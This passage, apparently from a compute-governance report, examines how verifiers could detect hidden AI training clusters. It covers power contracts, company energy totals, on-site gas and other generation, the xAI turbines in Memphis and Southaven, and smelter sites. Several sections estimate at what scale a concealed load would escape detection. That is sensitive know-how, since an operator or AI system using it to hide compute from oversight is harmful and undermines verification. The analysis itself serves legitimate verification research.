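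FERC's chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented from the first decision. He would have approved the request and required PJM to file regular reports on how the arrangement operated. Depending on their contents, those reports might have shown outsiders how the site was using power, which connection agreements don't show.

According to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*, the 2025 contract replaces the campus's direct connection with an ordinary retail supply, in which the plant sells to the grid and the local utility, PPL, delivers power to Amazon. In its annual report for 2025, Talen Energy expected to complete the transition in spring 2027. PPL's meters will then record the site's full load, which helps a regulator. But Talen Energy told investors that the new arrangement doesn't need FERC's approval, so outsiders lose a source of information.

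The contract also doesn't show how much power Amazon uses. It sets a range of 840 to 1,200 MW for 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 MW for 2032. If Amazon takes less than it promised, it pays Talen compensation up to a cap, so it could draw no power and still be within the contract. Drawing 1,920 MW all year would come to 16.8 TWh, nearly all of the roughly 17 TWh that Talen's share of the plant produced in 2025. The second-quarter 2026 results in Talen Energy (2026) include 14.1 TWh of generation, but that figure covers the company's whole fleet and can't be used to work out Amazon's load.

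Other deals reveal much less. Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026) announces a seven-year sale, starting in 2029, to an "investment grade counterparty". It names the power plant, Guernsey in Ohio, but not the buyer, which could be a technology company, a utility or a trader. The deal is for capacity, a promise that the plant will be available when the grid needs it, so it doesn't indicate how much electricity the buyer will use.

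### Subtracting known sites from a company's total

Company energy reports cover electricity already used, but the largest operators differ in how much they publish. In their 2025 reports, Meta and Apple listed the electricity use of individual data centers, while Google and Microsoft gave company totals. Amazon published no total for its electricity use.

A verifier with a total can calculate a remainder for the company, much like the residual in a national energy balance:

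remainder = company total − known data centers − offices and other known uses

If the company reports each site's consumption, most of the subtraction is simple. Otherwise the verifier has to estimate it from the site's capacity, which the commercial database that Guidi and colleagues used gave for only 397 of the 675 sites. Suppose a company reports 12 TWh for its data centers, and a verifier knows of 50 sites with the average capacity in that study, 39.9 MW. The researchers' range of assumptions about average use gives these results:

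| Average use of capacity | Estimated use of the 50 sites | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 8.4 TWh | 3.6 TWh |
| 58% | 10.1 TWh | 1.9 TWh |
| 70% | 12.2 TWh | −0.2 TWh |

The first remainder would be enough to power four undeclared 100 MW sites. The last is negative, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The verifier can't choose between the remainders without meter readings or better evidence of how heavily the company uses its sites.

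Even when the figures for each site are exact, a company's total depends on what it chooses to count. A company that rents data center space may count the electricity it uses there as its own or attribute it to the landlord. If both companies count it, a verifier who adds their totals will count it twice. A partner in a joint venture may report all of the site's electricity, none of it, or a share that matches its stake, depending on the accounting method.

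Suppose the company's total is 12 TWh, including 10.3 TWh for its own data centers and offices. It also rents 150 MW of data center space, which consumes 0.8 TWh at 60% average use, and owns half of a 200 MW joint venture, which consumes 1.2 TWh at 70%.

| What the total might include | Known use | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Own sites and offices | 10.3 TWh | 1.7 TWh |
| The above and rented space | 11.1 TWh | 0.9 TWh |
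| The above and half of the joint venture | 11.7 TWh | 0.3 TWh |
| The above and all of the joint venture | 12.3 TWh | −0.3 TWh |

The remainder in the second row is almost exactly what a 100 MW site uses in a year, while the remainder in the third is less than a 44 MW site uses. Many companies describe their accounting method in a footnote or appendix, and the verifier should read that description before treating a remainder as suspicious.

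If a company publishes its emissions but not its electricity use, a verifier can roughly estimate the electricity use by dividing the emissions by the grid's average emissions per MWh. This requires the "location-based" emissions figure, which reflects the average power on the local grids and ignores renewable contracts. A company that reports 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from grids that average 0.4 tonnes per MWh has used about 10 TWh. A 10% error in the grid average changes the estimate by about 1 TWh, which is more than a 100 MW site uses in a year. The "market-based" figure doesn't work for this calculation because renewable contracts can bring it close to zero.

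Growth in the largest companies' electricity use also makes an extra site hard to see. Google's data centers used 14.4 TWh in 2020 and 30.8 TWh in 2024. The average increase was 4.1 TWh a year, which is almost as much as five 100 MW sites would use in a year. A 44 MW site would account for 1.3% of the 2024 figure.

A more basic objection is that a company hiding a data center can leave it out of the published total, in which case the subtraction won't reveal it. The subtraction works only if the hidden site's bills pass through the company's normal accounts and the staff who add them up don't know, or don't care, that somebody wants the site kept secret. This is plausible if the company carelessly fails to declare a site, or if a few executives help hide one from its own government. Where the law requires cooperation, a verifier could ask for the invoices behind the total and check them against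 the utilities' records.

### Who leaves a paper trail?

Whether a power deal is disclosed depends heavily on the buyer and seller. Talen expected about $18 billion in revenue from its Amazon contract, which gave it a strong reason to tell shareholders. A contract for a 44 MW cluster would bring in about $27 million a year at an illustrative price of $70 per MWh. Talen's operating revenue was $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so it could include such a contract in its ordinary sales without mentioning the customer.

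Private companies generally have to disclose less to the public than listed ones. SpaceX, for example, disclosed its power figure for Colossus 2 in a securities filing only when it prepared to sell shares. A listed supplier, landlord or lender can still mention a private company in its own filings, so a verifier should search those too.

Government bodies may leave no commercial record. A military laboratory can draw power through its base's existing account, without signing a PPA or publishing an energy report. Secrecy rules can also cover private contractors. American securities law lets the head of a federal agency, with the president's authorization, exempt a company in writing from its duty to keep accurate books on matters of national security. A state hiding an AI project could use similar powers, and an outside researcher could not tell a suppressed record from one that never existed.

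### Green-power records in China

China's nearest equivalents to PPAs come from its renewable energy programs. Under green-power trading, which began in 2021, a factory or data center buys electricity from a wind or solar plant through a power exchange and receives the matching certificates. The plant can be in another province. The exchanges hold the details of each trade but publish mostly total volumes and prices, so a foreign verifier would learn little about any one buyer.

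Direct connections reveal more. Rules from May 2025 allow a renewable plant to supply a single user through a dedicated line, and provincial authorities decide which projects go ahead. If the project is also connected to the public grid, the user must consume at least 60% of the electricity the plant could generate and meet at least 30% of its total electricity needs from the plant.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of the user's load. If a project's plants could generate 500 GWh a year, the user must take between 300 and 500 GWh of it. The user's total consumption is then between 300 and about 1,670 GWh a year, or an average load of 34 to 190 MW. A project document that names the user or shows the route of the line would narrow down the user's location much better than this load estimate would.

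Data center developers have a reason to use these programs, because a 2024 government plan called for new data centers in designated hub regions to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025. Company reports also provide some information, since Hong Kong's stock exchange expects listed companies such as Tencent to publish their total energy use or explain why they haven't. But a state laboratory has no shareholders to inform, and it could buy ordinary grid power without entering either renewable program.

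## Can a data center escape notice by generating its own power?

A data center that generates all its own electricity can stay out of the utility's records, but it needs fuel, land or water in quantities that grow with its load. A 100 MW site running on natural gas burns about 20 million cubic feet a day, as much as roughly 110,000 American homes use. A half-megawatt site can run on a single engine with occasional deliveries of diesel.

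### Which records disappear

Behind-the-meter generation is power that a customer produces on its own side of the utility meter. A captive power plant belongs to a single industrial user or group, or supplies only that user. It may be on the user's site or some distance away, connected by a private line.

If a site has no grid connection, nobody files a connection request, and no utility builds a substation or meters the load. The EIA's main survey of American power plants covers those of 1 MW or more, but normally only if they connect to the grid. The owner's energy report may still include the site's energy use, as fuel burned rather than electricity bought.

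Many self-powered data centers also have a grid connection or plan to add one. The utility's meter records only the difference between what the site uses and what it generates. If a 100 MW site generates 70 MW on site, the meter shows 30 MW. A verifier who relied on that reading and assumed 1.5 kW per chip would estimate 20,000 H100s, when the site could hold about 67,000. The utility should at least know that the generators exist, because equipment that runs in parallel with the grid normally needs the utility's consent.

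The gap was even wider at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. Data Center Dynamics reports that the site initially had an 8 MW grid connection, which could have supplied at most 6% of the 139 MW of computing equipment running there by September 2024.

### How common on-site power had become by late 2026

*Bypassing the Grid*, by Thomas, chief executive of the energy-project tracker Cleanview, gives the most detailed American count. It lists 59 data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all the data center capacity planned in the United States. An earlier edition, from February 2026, listed 46 sites and 56 GW.

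| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Power plant under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

Three-quarters of the operating capacity belonged to xAI. Thomas expected the operating total to reach about 3 GW by the end of the year.

Worldwide figures are similar. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF found 2 GW of on-site gas power running at data centers in March and plans for about 114 GW across 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the United States. In September, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, which suggests that many of the plans are serious.

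Developers have an ordinary commercial reason to generate their own power. Thomas reports that a grid connection in northern Virginia can take as long as seven years, while an AI data center can earn $10–12 million per megawatt each year. A 100 MW site that opens three years early would earn at least an extra $3 billion.

A private power plant beside a data center is therefore weak grounds for suspicion, and it will become weaker as more of these projects open. This growth does less to hide small sites, because the 59 projects average about 1,500 MW each. A 44 MW gas plant would look more like the plants that many factories and universities run for themselves. In a country where only a handful of data centers generate their own power, a regulator could still check them all.

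### What a gas-fired site leaves behind

The fuel a site needs follows from its load and the efficiency of its generators. A 100 MW site uses 2,400 MWh of electricity a day. At 40% efficiency, its generators burn fuel containing:

2,400 MWh ÷ 0.40 = 6,000 MWh, or about 20,500 million British thermal units (Btu)

A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,040 Btu, so the site needs roughly 20 million cubic feet a day. A truck of liquefied gas carries the equivalent of a little over 800,000 cubic feet. Without a pipeline, the site would need about 24 truckloads a day.

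A data center that generates its power from pipeline gas leaves gas records in place of electrical ones. The gas company meters its use, and demand that stays flat all year stands out from that of homes, which peaks in cold weather. In the United States, interstate pipeline companies must also post daily the volumes scheduled at each delivery point. An outsider may learn more about a site from its gas use than from its electricity use, because electric utilities keep meter readings private. Pipelines that stay within one state, as many in Texas do, may publish less.

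National gas statistics are of little help. The site would use about 7 billion cubic feet a year, or 0.02% of American consumption. A 100 MW load takes the same share of the country's electricity, and both amounts are too small to distinguish from errors in the national totals.

New pipelines need approval, and the authorities can refuse. New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant to supply a 2.45 GW power plant at Project Jupiter, a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers had already switched from turbines to fuel cells, which, according to Thomas, emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide. Fuel cells leave less pollution for a verifier to measure, but they still need gas.

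Air permits can describe a site's main generators as well as its backup ones. Thomas's team found that the permits often name the turbine model and capacity when a press release doesn't. However, a 2025 Ohio law gives on-site power plants a 45-day approval process with no public notice or hearing. A state regulator would still hold the file, but outsiders would be less likely to learn about the plant before construction.

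Turbines and engines are also hard to buy in quantity. Five manufacturers account for 94% of the equipment that Thomas could identify, so a verifier with access to their sales records could ask where each large order went. Used equipment weakens this check. One developer bought turbines from an industrial plant in New Jersey, and another plans to use engines that once powered Boeing 747s.

GE Vernova claims it can install one of its trailer-mounted 35 MW turbines in 14 days. A verifier who relied on grid connection requests for early warning, or who bought satellite images only once a year, could therefore miss the start of a large training run.

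Once its generators are running, a data center that makes its own power is easier to detect by its heat than one that buys power. The 100 MW site burns fuel at a rate of 250 MW and releases that energy as heat, while a grid-supplied site with the same computers would release only 100 MW. The extra 150 MW leaves mostly through the generators' exhaust and cooling. Turbine exhaust is also far hotter than the air from a cooling system, at around 500°C for a simple turbine, so the stacks are bright in an infrared image.

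Carbon dioxide is less useful at this size. The site would emit about 1,100 tonnes a day, around a twentieth of what a 1,000 MW coal plant emits, and satellite estimates for large coal plants can be off by more than the site's entire emissions.

Thomas points out that batteries are another visible clue. The power draw of AI training can rise and fall faster than gas generators can follow, so developers add batteries to compensate. Colossus 1 had 324 MW of them by May 2025. Rows of battery containers beside gas turbines would be unusual at a paper mill, although they don't prove that the computers are training AI.

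### Coal, sunlight, rivers and reactors

A coal plant that supplied 100 MW would burn around 1,100 tonnes a day, enough to fill eleven railway wagons. It would also need a coal pile, a conveyor, a tall stack and somewhere to put the ash, all of which satellites can see. Building one for a secret data center would be slow and conspicuous. Taking power from an existing plant would be much harder to notice. The plant would burn the same amount of coal but send less electricity to the grid, so a verifier would have to compare its coal deliveries with its electricity sales. At a 1,000 MW plant, a 10% error in that comparison could again hide the full 100 MW. Factories with their own grids raise the same problem on a larger scale.

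Solar power needs no fuel deliveries, but it takes a lot of land. Supplying an average of 100 MW at a capacity factor of 25% requires 400 MW of panels, which would cover 1,000 hectares (10 square kilometers) at about 2.5 hectares per megawatt. The site would also need batteries for the night. Running at 100 MW for 14 hours takes 1,400 MWh, or about 360 of the containers that Meta's power supplier plans to install in Bowling Green, Ohio. Cloudy weeks and short winter days would require more panels and batteries, or a backup generator. Solar farms of this size are fairly common, but one with hundreds of battery containers and no line to the grid would be unusual.

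A data center beside a dam can use the river's power before it reaches the public grid. Its clearest trace is electricity that the dam should have exported but didn't. A verifier can estimate a dam's output from the flow through its turbines and the height the water falls:

power in MW = 0.00981 × flow × height × efficiency

The flow is in cubic meters per second and the height in meters. If 680 cubic meters of water a second fall 50 meters through turbines that are 90% efficient, the dam produces 300 MW. If the grid operator records only 200 MW from it, the other 100 MW has gone elsewhere. The test works best at small and medium-sized dams with good river data. A large dam has the same problem as a large coal plant. Water released through a spillway also produces no power.

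A nuclear plant can run for more than a year without new fuel, so a verifier can't monitor it by counting fuel deliveries. But civilian power reactors are large, few and well known. They also normally run near full power, so their missing exports to the grid would be easier to spot than a dam's.

Naval reactors are a harder case. Their output reaches the low hundreds of megawatts, but that figure normally refers to heat, only a fraction of which becomes electricity. Each of the two reactors on Russia's floating power plant, the Akademik Lomonosov, produces about 150 MW of heat and 35 MW of electricity. One such reactor could power a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s in about 126 days. It would also release 115 MW of heat into the surrounding water, which an infrared image might show.

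Only a few states can build naval reactors, and rival intelligence services already track their fleets and shipyards. But international inspectors generally have no access to the military reactors of nuclear-armed states, and a data center on a naval base would already have guards and closed airspace. A naval reactor could therefore plausibly power a cluster of about 20,000 chips, but only for a state willing to give up a scarce military asset.

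### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's data centers are the best-documented case of self-supply. Thomas dates the arrival of the first mobile gas generators in Memphis to June 2024. City officials had not known how the site would get its power, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm that opposes the turbines.

That August, the law center counted 18 generators without permits. Wittenberg (2025) reports in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* that xAI applied for permits only in the winter, six months after it began operating as many as 35 turbines.

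In spring 2025, SouthWings helped the opponents photograph the site from the air. Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reports 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, almost exactly that of a public utility's gas-fired power plant nearby. The mayor of Memphis claimed that only 15 were in use. Thermal images then showed heat coming from 33 (Willison, 2025, citing The Guardian).

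The county health department approved 15 turbines on July 2. A satellite image taken the day before showed at least 24, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). xAI later removed the turbines that the permit didn't cover.

By then xAI was preparing to repeat the approach for Colossus 2, its second Memphis site. It put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so a verifier who searched only Tennessee's permits would have found the data center but not the turbines.

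Evan Simon, a reporter for the environmental news organization Floodlight, flew a thermal drone there in early 2026. He launched it from a garden across the street, where fences and trees obscured the plant. According to Gillies in *Inside the reporting*, three experts examined the images and concluded that at least 15 turbines were running. Emails from the state regulator confirmed that 27 were on the site.

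| Date | Site | How outsiders learned the number | Turbines | Air permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | Claim by the law center | 18 on site | None |
| April 2025 | Memphis | Aerial photographs and thermal images | 35 on site, 33 giving off heat | None |
| July 1, 2025 | Memphis | Satellite image | At least 24 on site | 15, granted the next day |
| Early 2026 | Southaven | Thermal drone and public records | 27 on site, at least 15 running | None |
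| October 2026 | Southaven | Court ruling | 69 temporary turbines | None for these; 41 permanent turbines approved in March |

xAI's side argued in a webinar that temporary equipment needs no permit if it stays for no more than 364 days a year. When the Memphis permit arrived, the company told the broadcaster WREG that its pollution controls would make the plant the lowest-emitting of its kind in the country. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted a similar argument about temporary equipment. Scientific American reports that it let the turbines run without air permits if xAI removed each one within 12 months.

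The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the opposite view in January 2026. It had taken no enforcement action by April, according to *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, a statement from the senior Democrat on the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued that month. xAI replied that turbines on trailers are mobile sources of pollution, which need no such permits. Both xAI and the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, the department argued that stopping the turbines would threaten national security because the American military uses xAI's models. Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's request on October 19 and xAI's on October 30.

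The judge has not decided whether xAI is liable, and a request to halt the turbines is still pending, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. The company, now called SpaceXAI, says it will remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent 1.2 GW plant. Mississippi's regulator said the ruling did not bind it because it is not a party to the case. On November 30 the federal government asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

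The outcome matters to a verifier because air permits are one of the main records that on-site generation leaves. Under a 12-month exemption, an operator could finish three consecutive 100-day training runs before having to apply for a permit. If the judge's reading stands, operators will have to apply before they switch on the turbines.

Even a strict rule can be enforced only if someone notices a violation. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the state regulator realized only at a meeting in July 2026 that the company was already building on about 30 acres without water permits. Inspectors thought work at one of the properties had begun around the start of the year. Reporters, lawyers and neighbors were all watching the city at the time.

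The images from Memphis and Southaven show that outsiders can count turbines, tell which ones are hot, and use the count to make a rough estimate of power. Southaven's 27 turbines had a capacity of about 495 MW, so 15 average ones would produce up to 275 MW. The true figure could be lower, since an image of a hot stack doesn't show how much power the turbine is producing.

The investigators already knew about the site, however, because xAI had advertised Colossus 1 as the world's largest AI supercomputer. They could also fly over the plants, request official emails and interview residents. A foreign verifier facing a hostile state would still have satellite images, which were enough to count 24 turbines in Memphis. But free thermal images from satellites have pixels roughly 100 meters across, too coarse to separate one stack from the next.

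### At what size does self-supply stop working?

Koopmanschap and Barten write that avoiding power monitoring is "relatively straightforward at any scale" because an operator can generate power off the grid. They also suggest that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make this look normal. They are right if power monitoring means reading the utility's records, because a fully off-grid site doesn't appear in those records, whether its size is 100 kW or 1,000 MW.

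The objection to their view is that self-supply replaces one set of traces with another. How much that helps a verifier depends on how large the new traces are. The table shows what each power source would require for the training runs discussed earlier, if each run lasts 100 days on H100s. It assumes 40% efficiency for gas and diesel, and road tankers that carry 30,000 liters.

| Training run | Load | Gas per day | Or diesel | Or solar panels |
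|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.44 MW | 87,000 cubic feet | A tanker every 11 days | 4 hectares |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.4 MW | 870,000 cubic feet | About one tanker a day | 44 hectares |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 44 MW | 8.7 million cubic feet | 9 tankers a day | 440 hectares |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 440 MW | 87 million cubic feet | 88 tankers a day | 4,400 hectares |

Koopmanschap and Barten's view holds almost completely for the first row. A hospital's backup generator can be larger than 0.44 MW, and a fuel delivery every week or two attracts no attention. The exhaust and noise might help confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but a verifier could not search a whole country for them.

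A 4.4 MW site is only a little easier to find. One or two gas engines could power it, using fuel from an ordinary industrial gas connection. The gas company would know how much gas the site used, but would have many other customers with similar use. If the fuel came by road instead, daily tankers would be odd at a warehouse but normal at a fuel depot or a mine.

On-site generation starts to leave traces worth searching for at 44 MW. A site of this size needs a substantial gas connection and probably an air permit, and its exhaust carries tens of megawatts of heat. A national regulator could list every gas customer of this size and ask what each one does. A foreign intelligence service would find the search harder because it could not demand the gas company's records, and many factories generate as much power for themselves.

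A new self-powered site of about 100 MW or more is easier to see than one that buys from the grid, because it needs a power plant as well as a data center. A 440 MW site would burn more than four times as much gas as a 100 MW site. A state could build such a plant but could not reasonably expect to hide it from foreign satellites. Analysts might still mistake it for an ordinary power station or one of the many legitimate data centers that generate their own electricity.

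Two kinds of hidden project don't fit this pattern. One draws its power from a large existing plant, where 100 MW may be within the error of any outside estimate. The other spreads a training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn about twenty linked sites with 5,000 H100s each. Together they would draw 150 MW and burn about 30 million cubic feet of gas a day, but each site would burn only 1.5 million, about as much as a medium-sized factory.

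## Can a factory's electricity use mask a data center?

A large factory may already have the grid connection that a hidden cluster would need. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, chemical plants and paper mills run day and night at tens to hundreds of megawatts, often through a single connection. AI chips there would add little to a reading that is already high and flat. A verifier's main check is to compare the factory's electricity use with its output. This works best for aluminum, but even there the electricity used by several thousand chips can fall within the margin of error.

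### Matching electricity to metal

A smelter passes a strong current through a row of cells containing dissolved alumina, an oxide of aluminum. The chemistry fixes how much charge each tonne of metal needs, so the electricity use of the cells depends on only two other quantities:

MWh per tonne = 2.98 × cell voltage ÷ current efficiency

Current efficiency is the share of the current that produces metal. At 4.2 volts and 94% efficiency, the cells use 13.3 MWh per tonne. Conversion losses, fans and casting can raise the whole site's use to about 14.5 MWh per tonne.

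An aluminum smelter that draws 500 MW all year uses 4.38 million MWh, enough to make about 302,000 tonnes at 14.5 MWh per tonne. If 50 MW went to something else, the smelter would make only 272,000 tonnes, about 30,000 fewer than a verifier would expect. At 1.5 kW per chip, 50 MW can power 33,000 H100s, more than a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need to finish in 100 days.

However, smelters differ in efficiency. In about 2012, global best practice was 13.6 MWh per tonne and the Chinese average was 14.3, according to figures published by the Wilson Center. If a verifier assumes the average for a 500 MW smelter that achieves best practice, they will overlook 24 MW, enough to power about 16,000 H100s. Published figures also may not be comparable, since some cover only the cells and others the whole site.

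A company might also report metal it never made, but it would have to falsify its other records to match. Each tonne of aluminum takes a little under two tonnes of alumina, so a company that invented 30,000 tonnes of aluminum would need records of nearly 60,000 tonnes of alumina that no supplier delivered, and of metal that no customer received. If the alumina or the metal crosses a border, the verifier can also check the other country's trade records.

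As with the national statistics earlier, a load in the table stands out if it is at least twice the typical error. The errors are illustrative and assumed to be independent.

| What the verifier knows about a 500 MW smelter | Error in MWh per tonne | Error in output | Smallest load that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry averages and the company's own output figure | 5% | 5% | 70 MW |
| The type of cell, and output checked against trade records | 2% | 2% | 28 MW |
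| The plant's past performance, and weighed metal | 1% | 1% | 14 MW |

A verifier with only public figures could therefore miss the 50 MW diversion. One with good records would catch it, but would still miss the 4.4 MW load of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. The plant's past performance is also a poor baseline if the computers were there from the start, because the plant would always have looked slightly inefficient.

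Annual figures make a short run harder to see. A 50 MW cluster that runs for 100 days uses 120,000 MWh, enough to make about 8,300 tonnes of aluminum, or less than 3% of the smelter's yearly output. A verifier would need monthly production and meter data to see the full 10% gap.

Other industries are harder to check. The electricity a chip factory needs per wafer depends on how many layers each chip has, and manufacturers keep their output figures secret. A chemical plant may make dozens of products, and many paper mills generate part of their power by burning wood waste. A cryptocurrency mine has no physical product to weigh. Its expected share of new coins depends on its computing speed, but mining machines differ so much in efficiency that the verifier would also have to know which models the mine uses to estimate its electricity use.

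### From smelters and mines to AI data centers

Developers have begun to buy closed smelters for their grid connections. 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, cites an estimate that a new American smelter needs power at about $40 per MWh to compete, while a data center can still operate normally at about $115. For a 50 MW load, the difference is $33 million a year. The owner of a struggling smelter therefore has a commercial reason to switch to computing, even without any wish to evade an agreement.

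| Site | Earlier use | Power | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Smelter, closed in 2022 | 482 MW | Sold in early 2026; first capacity due in late 2027 |
| Massena East, New York | Smelter, closed in 2014; partly a bitcoin mine since 2018 | 435 MW, with 200 MW more requested | Sale of part of the site agreed in October 2026 |
| Eastalco, Maryland | Smelter | About 1,000 MW planned | Under development since 2021 |
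| Helios, Texas | Bitcoin mine | 800 MW | Leased to the cloud company CoreWeave in stages by August 2025 |
| Childress, Texas | Bitcoin mine | 750 MW, of which 200 MW of computing equipment is for Microsoft | Contract announced in November 2025 |

More industrial sites may become data centers. TradingPedia's *Alcoa Targets Data Center Buyers for Portfolio of Idle Sites* (2026) reports that Alcoa, an American aluminum company, wants to sell ten closed or partly closed sites to data center developers.

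Hawesville has the fullest public record. WKU Public Radio's *Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter* (2026) reported that TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company moving into AI, had bought the smelter after talks about restarting it failed. TeraWulf (2026) told the state government that it had signed an electricity supply agreement with two local utilities on March 20. The data center will reuse the smelter's transmission equipment, which had been mostly idle for four years, and TeraWulf will pay for any upgrades.

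In July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, agreed to lease the site for 20 years. w.media's *Anthropic signs 20-year lease for AI data center campus developed by TeraWulf* (2026) reports that the site should reach full capacity by early 2028, about two years after the sale, whereas a new grid connection in northern Virginia can take up to seven.

An outsider could therefore learn the location, owner, tenant and maximum load more than a year before the first chips were due to run. The computing capacity was less clear. Quartz (2026), citing TeraWulf, puts it at about 401 MW, but TeraWulf told Kentucky's attorney general it would be about 370 MW. At Epoch AI's figure of 1.22 kW per H100 for computing equipment, the difference would power about 25,000 chips.

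Alcoa disclosed less about the sale of Massena East. It announced a price of up to $315 million but didn't name the buyer. NYDIG, the company behind the bitcoin mine, plans to turn the whole site into a data center of up to 635 MW.

These conversions show that an existing industrial connection can power an AI data center without a new transmission line, so a verifier who watches only for new lines could miss the data center. They are weaker evidence that a working factory could hide a data center, because both Hawesville and Massena East had stopped making aluminum years earlier. A closed smelter that still draws hundreds of megawatts is easy to question, since it produces no aluminum that would account for the load.

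A secret project might also avoid some of the causes of this publicity. TeraWulf and Alcoa are listed companies with shareholders to inform. The Hawesville supply agreement needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator, and the utilities and TeraWulf answered two rounds of questions from the regulator's staff and the attorney general. A factory that kept operating under its old contract might have no new agreement for a regulator to review.

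### An aluminum group with its own grid

Checking a factory is harder when its owner also runs the power plants and the grid. The best-known example is China's Weiqiao group, a textile and aluminum producer based in Binzhou, Shandong province. *Coal power and privilege* (Slater, 2017) reported that Weiqiao had about 14.4 GW of coal plants there. After a dispute in 2009, Weiqiao replaced the national grid company as the area's main electricity supplier and sold surplus power to homes and businesses at low prices. The national grid company did not meter most of this electricity, so the authorities depended on Weiqiao to report its own use.

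In late 2015 it emerged that the Weiqiao group had illegally misreported its coal and electricity data. Slater writes that the correction raised the reported electricity use of China's non-ferrous metals industry by 25%, although the industry's output grew by less than 7%. The Wilson Center gives 286 TWh for aluminum smelting alone in 2012. On that basis, if the remaining 18 percentage points came from the correction, it amounted to more than 50 TWh, as much as nearly 60 sites of 100 MW would use in a year.

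Slater suggests that new rules on reporting carbon emissions may have prompted the correction, because emissions that didn't match the electricity figures would have stood out. If so, the case supports comparing independent records. But the discrepancy was hundreds of times the electricity a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs, so it doesn't show that the same comparison would reveal one data center.

China's environment ministry found in 2017 that Weiqiao had also illegally built 45 generating units since 2013 and that the local government had not taken effective measures to stop it, according to Yicai Global's *China Environment Ministry Names and Shames Local Governments, Enterprises Violating Overcapacity Reduction*. The ministry also found that Binzhou had falsely certified 2.44 million tonnes of unfinished smelting capacity as complete. A verifier who relied on local officials for either power or production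 figures would have used false data.

Outsiders have nevertheless located the plants. Global Energy Monitor's *Weiqiao Zouping-1 power station*, an entry in a public database of coal plants, gives exact coordinates for a plant of at least 3,960 MW. Six more entries (Weiqiao Zouping-7, Weiqiao Aluminum, Beihai New Area Heating, Weiqiao Zhanhua, Weiqiao Binzhou Public Heating and Weiqiao Town Public Heating) bring the total to at least 13.5 GW, though some units are not running. This is close to Slater's 14.4 GW, but it only weakly confirms his figure because he used data from CoalSwarm, the earlier name of Global Energy Monitor.

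Company records can understate the group's generating capacity because they divide it among different companies. SMM's *Weiqiao Aluminum & Electricity Expands Capacity Rapidly* (2017) gives 8.73 GW for the captive plants of one aluminum subsidiary, far below the group's total. Several units at the Weiqiao Aluminum station belong to Shandong Guoxu New Energy, so a search of ownership records for "Weiqiao" would miss them.

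A verifier who knows the capacity still knows little about how the group uses its power. Shandong Hongqiao, the group's aluminum business, produced about 6.5 million tonnes in 2025 (an English translation of its annual report misstates this as 654.5 million). SMM's *Hongqiao Holdings Relocates 2.176M mt Electrolytic Aluminum Capacity to Yunnan by End-2025* (2026) reports that the company had moved about 2.2 million tonnes of annual capacity to Yunnan, in southwestern China. If the Yunnan smelters ran at full capacity all year, around 4.4 million tonnes came from Shandong.

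| Shandong plants and smelters, rough annual figures | Electricity |
|---|---|
| 13.5 GW of coal plants running at 80% of capacity, the rate Slater gives for 2016 | 95 TWh |
| 4.4 million tonnes of aluminum at 13.6 MWh per tonne | 59 TWh |
| The same aluminum at 14.3 MWh per tonne | 62 TWh |
| Left for other uses | 32–35 TWh |

The uncertainty about smelting efficiency alone is 3 TWh a year, or a continuous load of about 350 MW. The remainder is ten times larger. Alumina refineries, textile mills and local customers presumably use much of it, and the plants may run less since the smelters moved. Without the group's internal meter readings, an outsider can't tell how much electricity each of these users takes, so a 100 MW data center could go unnoticed.

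The move to Yunnan offers another way to check for a hidden load. Wood Mackenzie estimated that moving 2 million tonnes of smelting capacity would cut Binzhou's coal use by around 9 million tonnes a year. If coal use fell by only 6 million tonnes, the other 3 million could generate about 9.5 TWh a year, enough to run another load of 1.1 GW continuously. This check would work only for a very large load, because a 100 MW site would reduce the expected saving by about 3%.

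In 2017 Emerson Analytics, a research firm that stood to profit if the share price fell, accused China Hongqiao, Weiqiao's listed aluminum company, of understating the cost of the electricity it generated. South China Morning Post's *China Hongqiao fights short-seller Emerson’s allegations of ‘profit inflation’* puts the alleged understatement at 11.7 billion yuan and reports that the company disputed the allegations. Even if Emerson was right, understating the cost of electricity doesn't imply that the company was hiding any electricity use.

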